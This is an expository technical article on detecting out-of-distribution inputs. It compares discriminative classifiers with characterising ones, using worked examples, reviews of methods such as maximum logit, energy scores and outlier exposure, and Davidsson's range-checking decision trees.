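# Discriminative and characterising classifiers for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

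## What the two kinds of classifier learn

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a photograph of an insect to a species. Most classifiers label every input, and when an input belongs to no class on the list, any label is wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. A classifier with an OOD detector can abstain, returning no label and passing the input to a person or a fallback.

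A discriminative classifier learns only what separates the training classes from one another. A characterising classifier learns a description of each class on its own, so it can detect that an input fits none of them. This should give it a clear advantage with unfamiliar inputs, but whether it does in practice depends on how good the descriptions are. In some settings, discriminative classifiers also produce scores that pick out unknown classes (classes that occur in use but were absent from training).

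Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes BugID, a project to assess the health of streams by photographing and counting the small animals in them. Its classifier covered 54 classes with an accuracy of about 90%. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples may also contain small rocks, leaves and trash. A simple estimate in 2011 gave an equal error rate of 20% for telling new classes from the 54 known ones, meaning that when both kinds of mistake were equally frequent, each occurred 20% of the time. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first dealing with the new classes.

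### Characteristic and discriminant descriptions

The distinction comes from symbolic machine learning, in which programs learn logical rules instead of numerical weights. Dietterich and Michalski (1979), in *Learning and Generalization of Characteristic Descriptions*, reviewed programs that learn structural descriptions from examples and compared methods by Buchanan, Hayes-Roth and Vere with one of their own. Michalski and Kaufman (1997), in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, still used "characteristic" for descriptions of the properties a group has in common, and "discriminant" for descriptions of the properties one group has and another lacks.

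*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) uses elephants to illustrate discriminative and characteristic rules. The discriminative rule is that an animal with a trunk is an elephant. One property is enough because no other animal in the comparison has it. The characteristic rule is that if an animal is an elephant, then it is heavy, large and gray, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. A tapir, which was not in the comparison, has a short trunk, so the discriminative rule would classify it as an elephant. The characteristic rule would exclude it because it has small ears and no tusks.

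Authors disagree about whether a characteristic description states sufficient or necessary conditions. Emde's *Inductive Learning of Characteristic Concept Descriptions from Small Sets of Classified Examples* treats them as sufficient, so anything that meets the description belongs to the class. The elephant rule states necessary conditions instead. An animal that lacks any of the six properties is not an elephant, but an animal with all six is not guaranteed to be one. Necessary conditions are enough for abstaining, so "characterising" has that sense from here on: a description collects what the known members of a class have in common, and an input's lack of these properties is a reason to withhold the label. Accepting an input because it has all of them is a further and riskier step, since an unknown class may share every property in the description. Strictly necessary properties are also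 rare in real data (some elephants have lost their tusks), so most characterising classifiers use a degree of fit.

Emde also links each kind of description to the mistakes it tends to produce. A learning program that looks for the most specific description covering the positive examples of a class tends to produce a characteristic description. One that looks for the most general description excluding the negative examples tends to produce a discriminant one. With many examples, both are likely to be right. With few, the most specific description usually covers only true members but misses many of them, while the most general one covers the members along with objects that do not belong. In Emde's soybean data, the most specific description that started from a single plant with the disease Diaporthe stem canker was correct but missed most cases, while the most general one covered every case.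 A characterising classifier with too little data will therefore tend to reject inputs it should accept.

A discriminative description can contain very little. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* prints two sets of rules for identifying the poisonous mushrooms in a collection of 8,124 records, a standard test for rule learners. A conventional learner's first rule was that a foul-smelling mushroom is poisonous, which covers 2,160 poisonous specimens and no edible ones. A learner that put more weight on keeping the positive examples produced a rule with five conditions, on the veil, the gills, bruising, the number of rings and the surface of the stalk, which covers 2,192 poisonous specimens and no edible ones. The two rules perform almost equally well on these records. A species from outside the records could fail to match the long rule on any of the five conditions,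 whereas the short rule tests only its smell.

### Probabilities, distances and ranges

In statistical classifiers the same contrast takes the form of two probabilities. The notation p(y|x) stands for the probability of class y given the input x, and p(x|y) for the probability of the input x among members of class y (for continuous measurements, its density). Bayes' rule connects them:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

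Here p(y) is the frequency of class y, and p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all the training classes. Dividing by p(x) matters for abstaining because it cancels any change in likelihood that all the classes share. If an input becomes a million times less likely under every class, p(y|x) does not change. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) directly and does not need to learn how likely x is. Dietterich concludes that anomaly detection needs p(x) instead, or p(x|y) for each class.

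A generative classifier is a characterising classifier that describes each class with a probability model of its inputs, p(x|y). Both p(y|x) and p(x) can be calculated from these models and the class frequencies. However, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, points out that a generative model has to capture the relations among all the features of an input, which in high dimensions requires either enormous training sets or strong assumptions. A generative model also covers the whole input space, although labelling needs precision only near the boundary between classes and detecting novel inputs needs only the sparse regions.

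Characterising is broader than estimating probabilities, because a description of the data can take other forms. A program can draw a boundary around a chosen share of the training data, or measure the distance from an input to the nearest training examples. It can also learn to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and treat a large reconstruction error as a warning. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving van from 1992, in which a poor reconstruction of the input image was a reason to distrust the steering angle. Davidsson's work on characterising classifiers used a list of ranges, one for each measured feature. To make a classifier from any of these methods, the designer has to apply it to each class separately, because a single boundary around all the training data can flag an unusual input but cannot identify the class of an ordinary one.

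Which outliers a description catches depends on its form. Dietterich fits a normal distribution to 100 points with two positively correlated features, which both have a mean of 2 and have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The point (3, −2) lies one standard deviation from the mean on the first feature and two on the second, so a description that set a separate, moderately wide range for each feature would accept it. But because the features are correlated, a high first value rarely occurs with a low second one. The point's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its density, is 9.6, compared with 2.2 at the mean, so its density is about 1,600 times lower.

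### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier has reason to abstain when an input fits several classes or when it fits none. Hendrickx and colleagues call the first case ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection.

Ambiguity arises where classes overlap, so that the same measurements occur in more than one class. It also arises where the chosen type of model cannot represent the true boundary, for instance when a model that can only draw straight lines is applied to classes that only a curve can separate. More training data fixes neither problem. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) describes ambiguous points geometrically, as those close to a decision boundary or in a region of overlap. An input can be novel because the training set did not cover the situation, a sensor broke, conditions drifted, or someone constructed the input to mislead the classifier.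 Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that discriminative models support only ambiguity rejection, models of distance or data density support only novelty rejection, and full probability models support both.

One measurement and two classes are enough to see why. Let classes A and B be equally common, with normally distributed measurements, means of 0 and 4, and a standard deviation of 1. The log odds, which are the logarithm of p(B|x) divided by p(A|x), come to

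x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 8

Suppose the discriminative classifier abstains when neither class reaches a probability of 0.95, and the characterising classifier abstains when x is more than 3 standard deviations from both means.

| x | Log odds for B | Probability of B | Distance to the nearer mean | Discriminative classifier | Characterising classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0 | answers B | answers B |
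| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | abstains | accepts; both classes fit |
| 20 | 72 | almost exactly 1 | 16 | answers B | abstains |

At x = 20 the odds in favour of B are about 10³¹ to one, far higher than at x = 4, where B is most typical. Yet x = 20 is 16 standard deviations from B's mean, where B produces almost no inputs. The odds are still correct as a comparison of the two classes, and they keep growing because A becomes implausible even faster than B does. The situation reverses at x = 2, where the odds are even and the discriminative classifier abstains, but a novelty check does not flag the input because it lies within 3 standard deviations of both means.

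Each classifier misses something the other detects, but the characterising classifier can more easily make up for this. It can count how many of its descriptions fit, or compute the odds if its descriptions are probability models. The discriminative classifier cannot recover p(x|y) from p(y|x), because different class distributions can give the same p(y|x). For example, two classes with means of −16 and 20 and a standard deviation of 3 give exactly the same log odds, 4x − 8, but for them x = 20 is the most typical value for B.

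*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) combines both checks in one rule. The rule assigns an input to a class only if the input lies within the range of that class's training examples (support) and fits that class better than the rival classes (uniqueness). Two further conditions concern the mix of classes in the neighbourhood and the separation between classes. The rule measures support by the distance to the nearest training examples and calibrates the limit separately for each class, so compact and diffuse classes can have different limits. On the line, x = 20 fails the support condition and x = 2 fails the uniqueness condition.

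*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a more radical objection, which affects both kinds of classifier. A confidence score measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, which goes wrong in cases such as x = 20. A distance in feature space (the space of internal values that a trained network computes before its final layer) measures whether the features are far from those in training. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and the paper concludes that supervised models trained on known classes are misspecified for this purpose, with no easy fix. The objection to distances applies to any characterising classifier that takes its features from a discriminative network, because the network may have discarded the property that distinguishes an unknown class. Even a perfect description of A and B would accept an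 unknown class whose measurements cluster around 4. Detectors therefore cannot establish an input's origin with certainty, but they can still be useful, because many unknown classes may fall elsewhere. How many do has to be found by experiment.

### Unknown classes and changed appearance

"Out-of-distribution" covers two situations that call for different behaviour. In one, the input belongs to an unknown class, such as a mayfly species outside the 54, and the classifier should abstain. In the other, the input belongs to a known class but looks different because the laboratory has changed its camera or lighting. The input still has a correct label, so abstaining helps only if the classifier would have got it wrong.

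Dietterich draws a similar distinction between two experimental designs. In the first, a researcher trains on one data set, such as handwritten digits, and mixes in another, such as pictures of clothing, at test time. In the second, the researcher divides the classes of a single data set, for example by training on the digits 1 to 5 and testing on all ten. Dietterich considers the first design usually easier, because images from different collections differ in their overall statistics. He also thinks it rarely resembles real use, since a postal-code reader is unlikely to receive a picture of a shirt, but he makes an exception for changes in how people collect the images. A high score on the first design is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find unknown classes.

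Characterising also has a drawback when appearance changes. A discriminative classifier can ignore the lighting if it does not help to separate the classes. A description of everything the training images have in common may include the lighting, in which case a new lamp makes every insect look novel. Dietterich lists this sensitivity to nuisance novelty as a weakness of density estimation, and sensitivity to irrelevant features as a weakness of distance and reconstruction methods.

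### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector gives each input a numerical score and abstains when the score crosses a threshold. Detectors may reject either low or high scores. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the highest class probability and rejects inputs below the threshold. *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022), which identifies internet services from encrypted traffic, uses novelty scores and replaces the label with "unknown" above the threshold. Its threshold is typically the 95th percentile of the scores of known validation samples, so 5% of known inputs cause a false alarm, where the detector flags an in-distribution input as OOD. On the line, the limit of 3 standard deviations causes a false alarm for about one known input in 740.

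The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution input. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and a value of 1 is perfect while 0.5 is chance. For an unknown class centred on x = 20, with standard deviation 1, the confidence score has an AUROC of almost 0 and the distance to the nearer mean has one of almost 1. If the unknown class is centred on x = 2 instead, the confidence score's AUROC rises to about 0.86, because the inputs now fall where the two known classes are about equally likely. An AUROC below 0.5 may also indicate a fault in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose OOD set included one of the training classes; correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

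FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. Dietterich recommends a measure with a similar name, which is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise false alarms when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Readers comparing figures from two papers need to check which measure each one uses.

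Neither measure accounts for whether the labels are right. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. A classifier can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest inputs, but this also lowers its coverage. Without abstention, the discriminative classifier on the line has a coverage of 100% and an error rate of 2.3%. With the 0.95 threshold, it abstains between x = 1.26 and x = 2.74, coverage falls to 90%, and selective risk falls to 0.35%. These figures assume that every input comes from A or B. If one input in twenty comes from an unknown class around x = 20, the classifier answers nearly all of those inputs and gets them all wrong, and its selective risk rises to 5.9%.

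## Taking an abstention score from a discriminative classifier

A neural network classifier computes one logit for each class, a raw number that may be positive or negative, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Three common abstention scores use only these numbers, so a designer can add any of them to a finished network without retraining it. With K classes and logits f₁ to f_K, the softmax function gives the probability of class k as

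p(y = k | x) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these values, and the maximum logit is the largest f_k. The energy combines all the logits:

E(x) = −log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

The classifier abstains when the chosen maximum is too low or the energy is too high. Three invented sets of logits show how the scores differ.

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
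|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 5 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.976 | 10 | −10.02 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.976 | 5 | −5.02 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | 5 | −6.10 |

The logits in the first row are those in the second row plus 5. The added 5 cancels in the softmax division, so the softmax probabilities are equal, while the maximum logit and the energy differ by 5. In the third row, the classes tie, so the softmax probability drops to its lowest possible value. But the maximum logit is the same as in the second row, and the energy is slightly more typical of known inputs. The softmax probability therefore responds to ambiguity, while the other two scores respond more to the overall size of the logits.

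ODIN, an earlier method, divided the logits by a large constant before applying the softmax. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies traced ODIN's success to this step, which brings the score closer to the logits. The score depends on the gap between the highest logit and the average logit, so it still cannot separate the first two rows.

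*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposes replacing the softmax probability with the energy. In one example, a network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Its softmax probabilities for a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD collections, using the energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell on house numbers and on textures.

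Liu and colleagues also describe the energy as aligned with the density of the inputs, but the standard training loss does not guarantee this. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same function of x to every logit leaves it unchanged but can change the energy by any amount. Any link between energy and density therefore comes from how training happens to set the overall level of the logits.

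### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence can become arbitrarily high as an input moves away from the training examples. Their proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line drawn outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others keeps growing.

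Suppose two logits in the last region are 0.5t and 0.3t at distance t. The softmax probability of the leading class is 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 50. The maximum logit rises from 5 to 25, so it also makes the more distant input look more familiar. The log odds of 4x − 8 in the earlier example with classes A and B grew for the same reason.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical coefficients within a region. Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that use only the classifier's outputs cannot detect these inputs. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute logits from how close an input is to the training examples. Far from these examples, the logits approach zero and the classes become equally probable. But pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.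 It shows that the architecture does not prevent high confidence far from the training examples, but it does not show how often real photographs cause it.

### Better classifiers, better detection

The scores often work on photographs, and they work better when the classifier is more accurate. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained networks on some classes of a data set and tested whether they could detect images from the others. Across the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones was 0.95. They then tested networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, on two further sets of 1,000 classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes close to the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories, and 0.63 for distant ones. Within a single family of networks, ResNet,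 it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues then improved the classifier through longer training, more varied image augmentation and softer target labels. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, this raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.577 to 0.827. Switching to the maximum logit added only 0.003. On CIFAR-10, with six known and four unknown classes, better training raised the AUROC from 0.677 to 0.901, and the maximum logit raised it further to 0.936.

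Earlier claims for characterising methods should be read in light of this result. OpenHybrid, which fits a density model to a classifier's features, had a published AUROC of 0.950 on CIFAR-10, higher than the improved maximum logit's, and 0.793 on TinyImageNet, which was lower. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce OpenHybrid's published performance with their shorter training, so the comparison is not on equal terms. With the same improved training as the maximum logit, ARPL+CS, another specialised method, had an average AUROC within 0.0003 of the maximum logit's. Comparisons that leave out accuracy on the known classes can therefore credit a detection method with gains that came from a better classifier.

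Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. When a calibrated classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.8, it is right 80% of the time, and more accurate networks should come closer to this. But calibration concerns inputs from the training distribution. The classifier for A and B was perfectly calibrated and still gave B a probability close to 1 at x = 20. We need some account of what the network computes from unknown photographs to explain why they tend to get low scores.

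### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) offer such an account in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. A network computes many features of an image, each responding to some visual pattern, and each logit is a weighted sum of these features. They propose that the maximum logit detects unknown classes mainly because familiar features are missing, without the network needing to recognise anything new. An unknown object activates fewer of the features with positive weights, so no class gets a high logit.

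In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about 10 features above a level of 1, while images of the other four activated about 6. To check that the missing features described the object and not its background, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which each object's outline is marked. They trained a network on eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven, including cats, cars and sofas. In photographs of the eight training classes, they blurred the object, left the background sharp and recorded how each feature changed. If blurring weakened a feature, they counted it as responding to the object.

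They then compared each image of an unknown class with the average known image and attributed the drop in its highest logit to different types of feature. For the image with the lowest maximum logit, object features accounted for a drop of about 7.5. Of this, 6.2 came from weaker presence features with positive weights, and 1.1 came from features with negative weights that are normally inactive when the object is present. Across all 857 images of unknown classes, presence features with positive weights explained nearly all the variation in the score. These features were stronger than average in the images that the detector scored as most familiar, so the same mechanism explains the misses.

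The blurring experiment is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but the blur left the object's outline intact, so features that respond only to the outline did not count as object features. The detector was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.67.

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions as well:

- **The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance**, which measures how far an input lies from the class averages in feature space and gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the class. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.63 on five tests, against 0.73 to 0.88 for the maximum logit.
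- **Hiding a known object should cause false alarms.** When they blurred the known objects and left the unknown ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- **Training on additional classes should help.** With 10 known and 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The score still used only the logits of the 10 known classes.

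The first and third results could also have other explanations, because irrelevant features can make a distance less reliable for many reasons and richer features should help almost any detector. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports further results consistent with the hypothesis. A detector trained on handwritten digits was worse at rejecting characters from other alphabets than at rejecting noise, which shares fewer features with digits. This is weak support because nearly any theory would predict the same result.

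The hypothesis helps to explain how a discriminative classifier can detect unknown classes. A rule that identifies elephants only by their trunks would accept a tapir, but a network that has to separate many classes learns many features and adds up the evidence from them. A high logit therefore requires several of a class's usual properties, as a characteristic description would. However, the logit reflects only properties that helped to separate the training classes.

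Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis also predicts where the scores will fail. Besides hidden objects, they name photographs that show a familiar object beside an unknown one, since the familiar object alone produces a high logit. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. They also expect that an attacker could easily alter an unknown object's image to raise one logit. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that this should be easier than causing a false alarm, because the attacker only has to amplify some familiar features rather than suppress all of them.

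Unknown classes that closely resemble a known one are hard to detect even without an attacker. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, call this the "familiarity trap". Vaze and colleagues had already measured the effect on photographs of birds, where the maximum logit's AUROC was 0.883 for species that shared few attributes with the known ones and 0.793 for more similar species. In ImageNet, choosing closer unknown classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

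Lang and colleagues used an image collection covering 10,000 species and trained their networks from scratch, so that no earlier training could have included the unknown species. They found that the best score depends on how closely the unknown species are related to the known ones. For close relatives, logit and softmax scores did better than the disagreement among several networks or the distance to the nearest training image. Near OOD inputs are hard for logit and softmax scores, but using a distance instead does not necessarily help.

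### The objection that the scores measure something else

Several experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* support its objection to confidence scores and feature distances. In one, a network trained only on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Its training had never required it to learn features that separate dogs from trucks. The opposite error occurs when a known input is ambiguous. ImageNet photographs that show several known classes get uncertain labels, and logit-based scores separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

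The paper also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including some of the largest then available, against three OOD collections. The average FPR95 was above 60% for the softmax probability, the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy (the spread of the probabilities over the classes). In another test, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than chance. This result is less serious than it looks because the caption pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the model could still have answered them correctly.

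Methods that measure distance in feature space have related problems. In a network trained to separate airplanes, cats and trucks, the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The paper's estimate of how much any feature-based method could achieve comes from a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and OOD images, which a real detector could not be. Even with the largest network, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5% short of perfect on the hardest collection. The paper treats this shortfall as irreducible error, although a non-linear classifier might recover some of it. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

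The objection extends to generative models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio of its likelihood under the OOD source to p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine this ratio. The paper gives an example in which known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 assigns low density to values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model with its mean far to the left assigns lower density to higher values and reaches about 0.92. A model that describes the known data better can therefore be worse at detecting a particular unknown class. But the designer would need to know in advance which side the unknown inputs fall on to choose the wrong model.

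The successes that Vaze and colleagues reported are compatible with these failures. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.728 on the closer ImageNet classes, which is well above chance, but a score with that AUROC can still have an FPR95 above 60%. The paper's own test of 54 networks showed a nearly linear relation between accuracy and AUROC up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, the results varied more and depended on what the networks had seen in earlier training. Some of the best networks had already seen the supposedly unknown classes, a problem that Vaze and colleagues also noted in one of their networks.

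The objection is strongest when there are few training classes. A classifier can separate cars from trucks using few features, and a dog may happen to share them. Separating 1,000 classes takes many more features, and Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 additional classes suggests that this makes a large difference. The criticism about confusing label uncertainty with novelty also applies more to the softmax probability than to the maximum logit, which does not fall when two classes tie. But the maximum logit is still unreliable, with an average FPR95 above 60%.

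Some of the information needed may still be in the network. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in the final layer suppress features that do little to separate the known classes but could help to identify unknown ones. Their score uses the features both before and after this weighting. They report that it needs both for full performance and significantly outperforms earlier methods. The score would recover properties that the logits discard, but not those that the network never computed.

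### Changing the training

One-versus-rest classification keeps discriminative training but replaces the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class, 1/(1 + exp(−f_k)), trained to separate that class from all the others. The classifier abstains when every output is low. For logits of −3, −5 and −6, the maximum softmax probability is 0.84, but the yes/no outputs are 0.047, 0.007 and 0.002. Adding the same number to every logit changes the yes/no outputs but not the softmax probabilities, so one-versus-rest training also determines the overall level of the logits.

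The method assumes that an unknown input will fall on the "no" side of every boundary between one known class and the rest. With only two classes it does not help, because "not A" means B, and the output for B at x = 20 is still almost 1. With more classes, "the rest" still consists of training classes, so training an output to separate cats from airplanes and trucks does not teach it to reject a dog.

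A second approach adds outliers, which are examples from outside the known classes, to the training data. Outlier exposure trains the network to give all classes equal probability on these examples. Liu and colleagues instead trained the network to give them high energy, using a large collection of web images with those in the CIFAR data sets removed. This reduced the average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 from 33% to 3.3%, while outlier exposure reached 8.5%. Both methods assume that the training outliers resemble the unknown inputs the classifier will receive, which is plausible when both are photographs and the training collection is broad.

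*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of unknown classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. A network trained to be uncertain about unusual images may no longer recognise a known insect under different lighting.

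Hein and colleagues used noise instead of collecting outliers. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, smoothed the result and trained the network to have low confidence on it. In a stronger version, they changed each noise image slightly, in the way that raised confidence most, and trained on the changed image. They report lower confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, with a similar error rate on the original task. This approach relies on low confidence on noise carrying over to meaningful images, which is doubtful for near OOD inputs.

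Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, generated outliers close to the known classes and put them in an additional "unknown" class. They argue that a classifier that gives the known classes equal probabilities near the edge of the data will not necessarily do so further out, and the theorem on ReLU networks supports this by showing that confidence can rise again. The "unknown" class can instead cover the whole region outside the known data, provided that the outliers surround that data. To get this coverage, they used a generative model to move some training images off the surface on which the data lie and to generate others at its edges.

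With handwritten digits as the known classes and letters as the unknown ones, the method had an FPR95 of 1.6%, compared with 31% for a method that trained for equal probabilities on generated outliers. Accuracy on the digits fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%. The experiments used only handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing as known data, and surrounding the known classes is likely to be much harder for large photographs. The method also needs a generative model to find the edges of the known classes, so it still requires part of the work of characterising them.

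Collected examples make an "unknown" class simpler to train, but they may cover too few kinds of out-of-distribution input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

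Dietterich and Guyer's additional classes serve a different purpose. Each keeps its own label, so the network has to learn what separates it from the others. Their method assumes that the features needed to tell those classes apart will also separate future unknown classes from the known ones, even if future inputs don't resemble the additional classes as a whole.

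## Describing each class by ranges of measured features

Outlier exposure and additional training classes both require examples from outside the known classes. A different approach describes each known class from its own members. In the simplest version, the description is a range for each measured feature, and the classifier abstains when any value falls outside its range. Paul Davidsson developed this approach between 1995 and 1999.

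One of his applications was a coin-sorting machine, described in *Coin classification using a novel technique for learning characteristic decision trees* (Davidsson, 1996). Such a machine is trained on examples of the denominations it should accept, but people also put foreign coins into it. An ordinary decision tree assigns every foreign coin to one of the known denominations. A coin-recognition competition addressed this problem again in 2006.

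ID3, a standard decision-tree learner, picks the feature that best separates the classes in the training examples, divides the examples by their values on that feature, and repeats this within each group until every group contains a single class. These final groups are the leaves of the tree, and each is labelled with its class. Suppose the first test is whether a coin's diameter is below 22 mm, and every training coin that passes is of denomination A. A foreign coin 15 mm wide and twice as heavy as an A is also labelled A, because the path to that leaf includes no test of weight. Every possible coin reaches some leaf, so the tree never rejects a coin as unknown.

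### Adding ranges to the leaves

Davidsson (1995), in *ID3-SD*, keeps the tree and adds a further check at each leaf:

1. Grow the tree in the usual way.
2. At each leaf, take the training examples that ended up there and calculate the mean m and standard deviation σ of every feature, including those the tree did not test on the way.
3. Choose α, the share of genuine values that may fall outside a range, and find the corresponding multiplier λ.
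4. Accept the leaf's label only if every feature of the new input lies between m − λσ and m + λσ. Otherwise, treat the input as a member of an unknown class.

Singh (2005), in *IC 2*, gives the formula that connects α and λ:

P(m − λσ < x < m + λσ) = 1 − α

Assuming that the feature follows a normal distribution within the class, an α of 0.05 gives a λ of 1.96, and an α of 0.01 gives 2.58. If the coins at a leaf have a mean diameter of 25.0 mm and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, the accepted diameters range from 24.80 to 25.20 mm for an α of 0.05 and from 24.74 to 25.26 mm for an α of 0.01.

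Davidsson compared ID3-SD with a simpler method that uses the lowest and highest training values as the limits. This method produces a maximum-specific description, the narrowest set of ranges that covers all the training examples. It needs no assumption about the distribution, but the designer cannot adjust how strict it is, because that depends only on the training examples. With n examples of a continuous feature, a new member of the class is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1). This is 9.5% with 20 examples and 2% with 100. Emde also found that most-specific descriptions learned from few examples miss many true members.

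Minimum and maximum values are also vulnerable to single errors. If one of 100 training coins is bent and measures 26.0 mm, that becomes the upper limit. The bent coin increases the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.14 mm, but the upper limit of the 99% range rises only to 25.37 mm.

Davidsson tested both methods on measurements of iris flowers, chemical analyses of wines and data from a coin-sorting machine. He concluded that ID3-SD is preferable in many applications because the designer can control how far it generalises beyond the training examples. In the work on coins, he treats this control as essential, because the owner of a vending machine has to balance annoying customers by rejecting too many genuine coins against losing money by accepting too many foreign ones.

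### The cost of checking many features

An input must fall within every range, so false alarms accumulate across features. Suppose a machine measures five independent features of a coin, and each range contains 95% of genuine coins. The machine accepts only 77% of genuine coins (0.95⁵). With 99% ranges, it accepts 95% (0.99⁵). With 20 features, these figures fall to 36% for 95% ranges and 82% for 99% ranges.

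Wider ranges also accept more foreign coins. The table adds an invented foreign coin that matches the genuine one on four features but is on average three standard deviations wider.

| Range for each feature | λ | Genuine coins accepted | Foreign coins accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.96 | 77% | 12% |
| 99% | 2.58 | 95% | 32% |
| 99.99% | 3.89 | 99.95% | 81% |

A foreign coin that differed by ten standard deviations would fail under all three settings, so the choice of α matters mainly for near OOD inputs.

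Real features are rarely independent. A coin that is slightly too thick is usually slightly too heavy as well, so the same coins tend to fail both checks. If the features are normally distributed, independence gives the lowest share of genuine coins accepted, so five 95% ranges together accept between 77% and 95% of them. A designer can measure the actual share on genuine coins kept out of training. Some methods use such coins to set the limits, with a statistical guarantee for each class that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

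Ranges can also fail when features are correlated. Like Dietterich's point at (3, −2), a coin that is thick but light may pass both ranges even though no genuine coin has that combination. Davidsson (1999) reports that his statistical method can handle dependencies among features and control the degree of generalisation.

### Discriminating first and characterising second

ID3-SD uses the tree only to choose a label, and Davidsson argued from the start that the same check could follow any program that learns from examples. *Integrating Models of Discrimination and Characterization for Learning from Examples* (Davidsson, 1997) turned this into a general scheme. A discriminative classifier first chooses among the known classes. A characterising step then checks whether the input fits the chosen class, using a description that distinguishes the class "against all possible categories".

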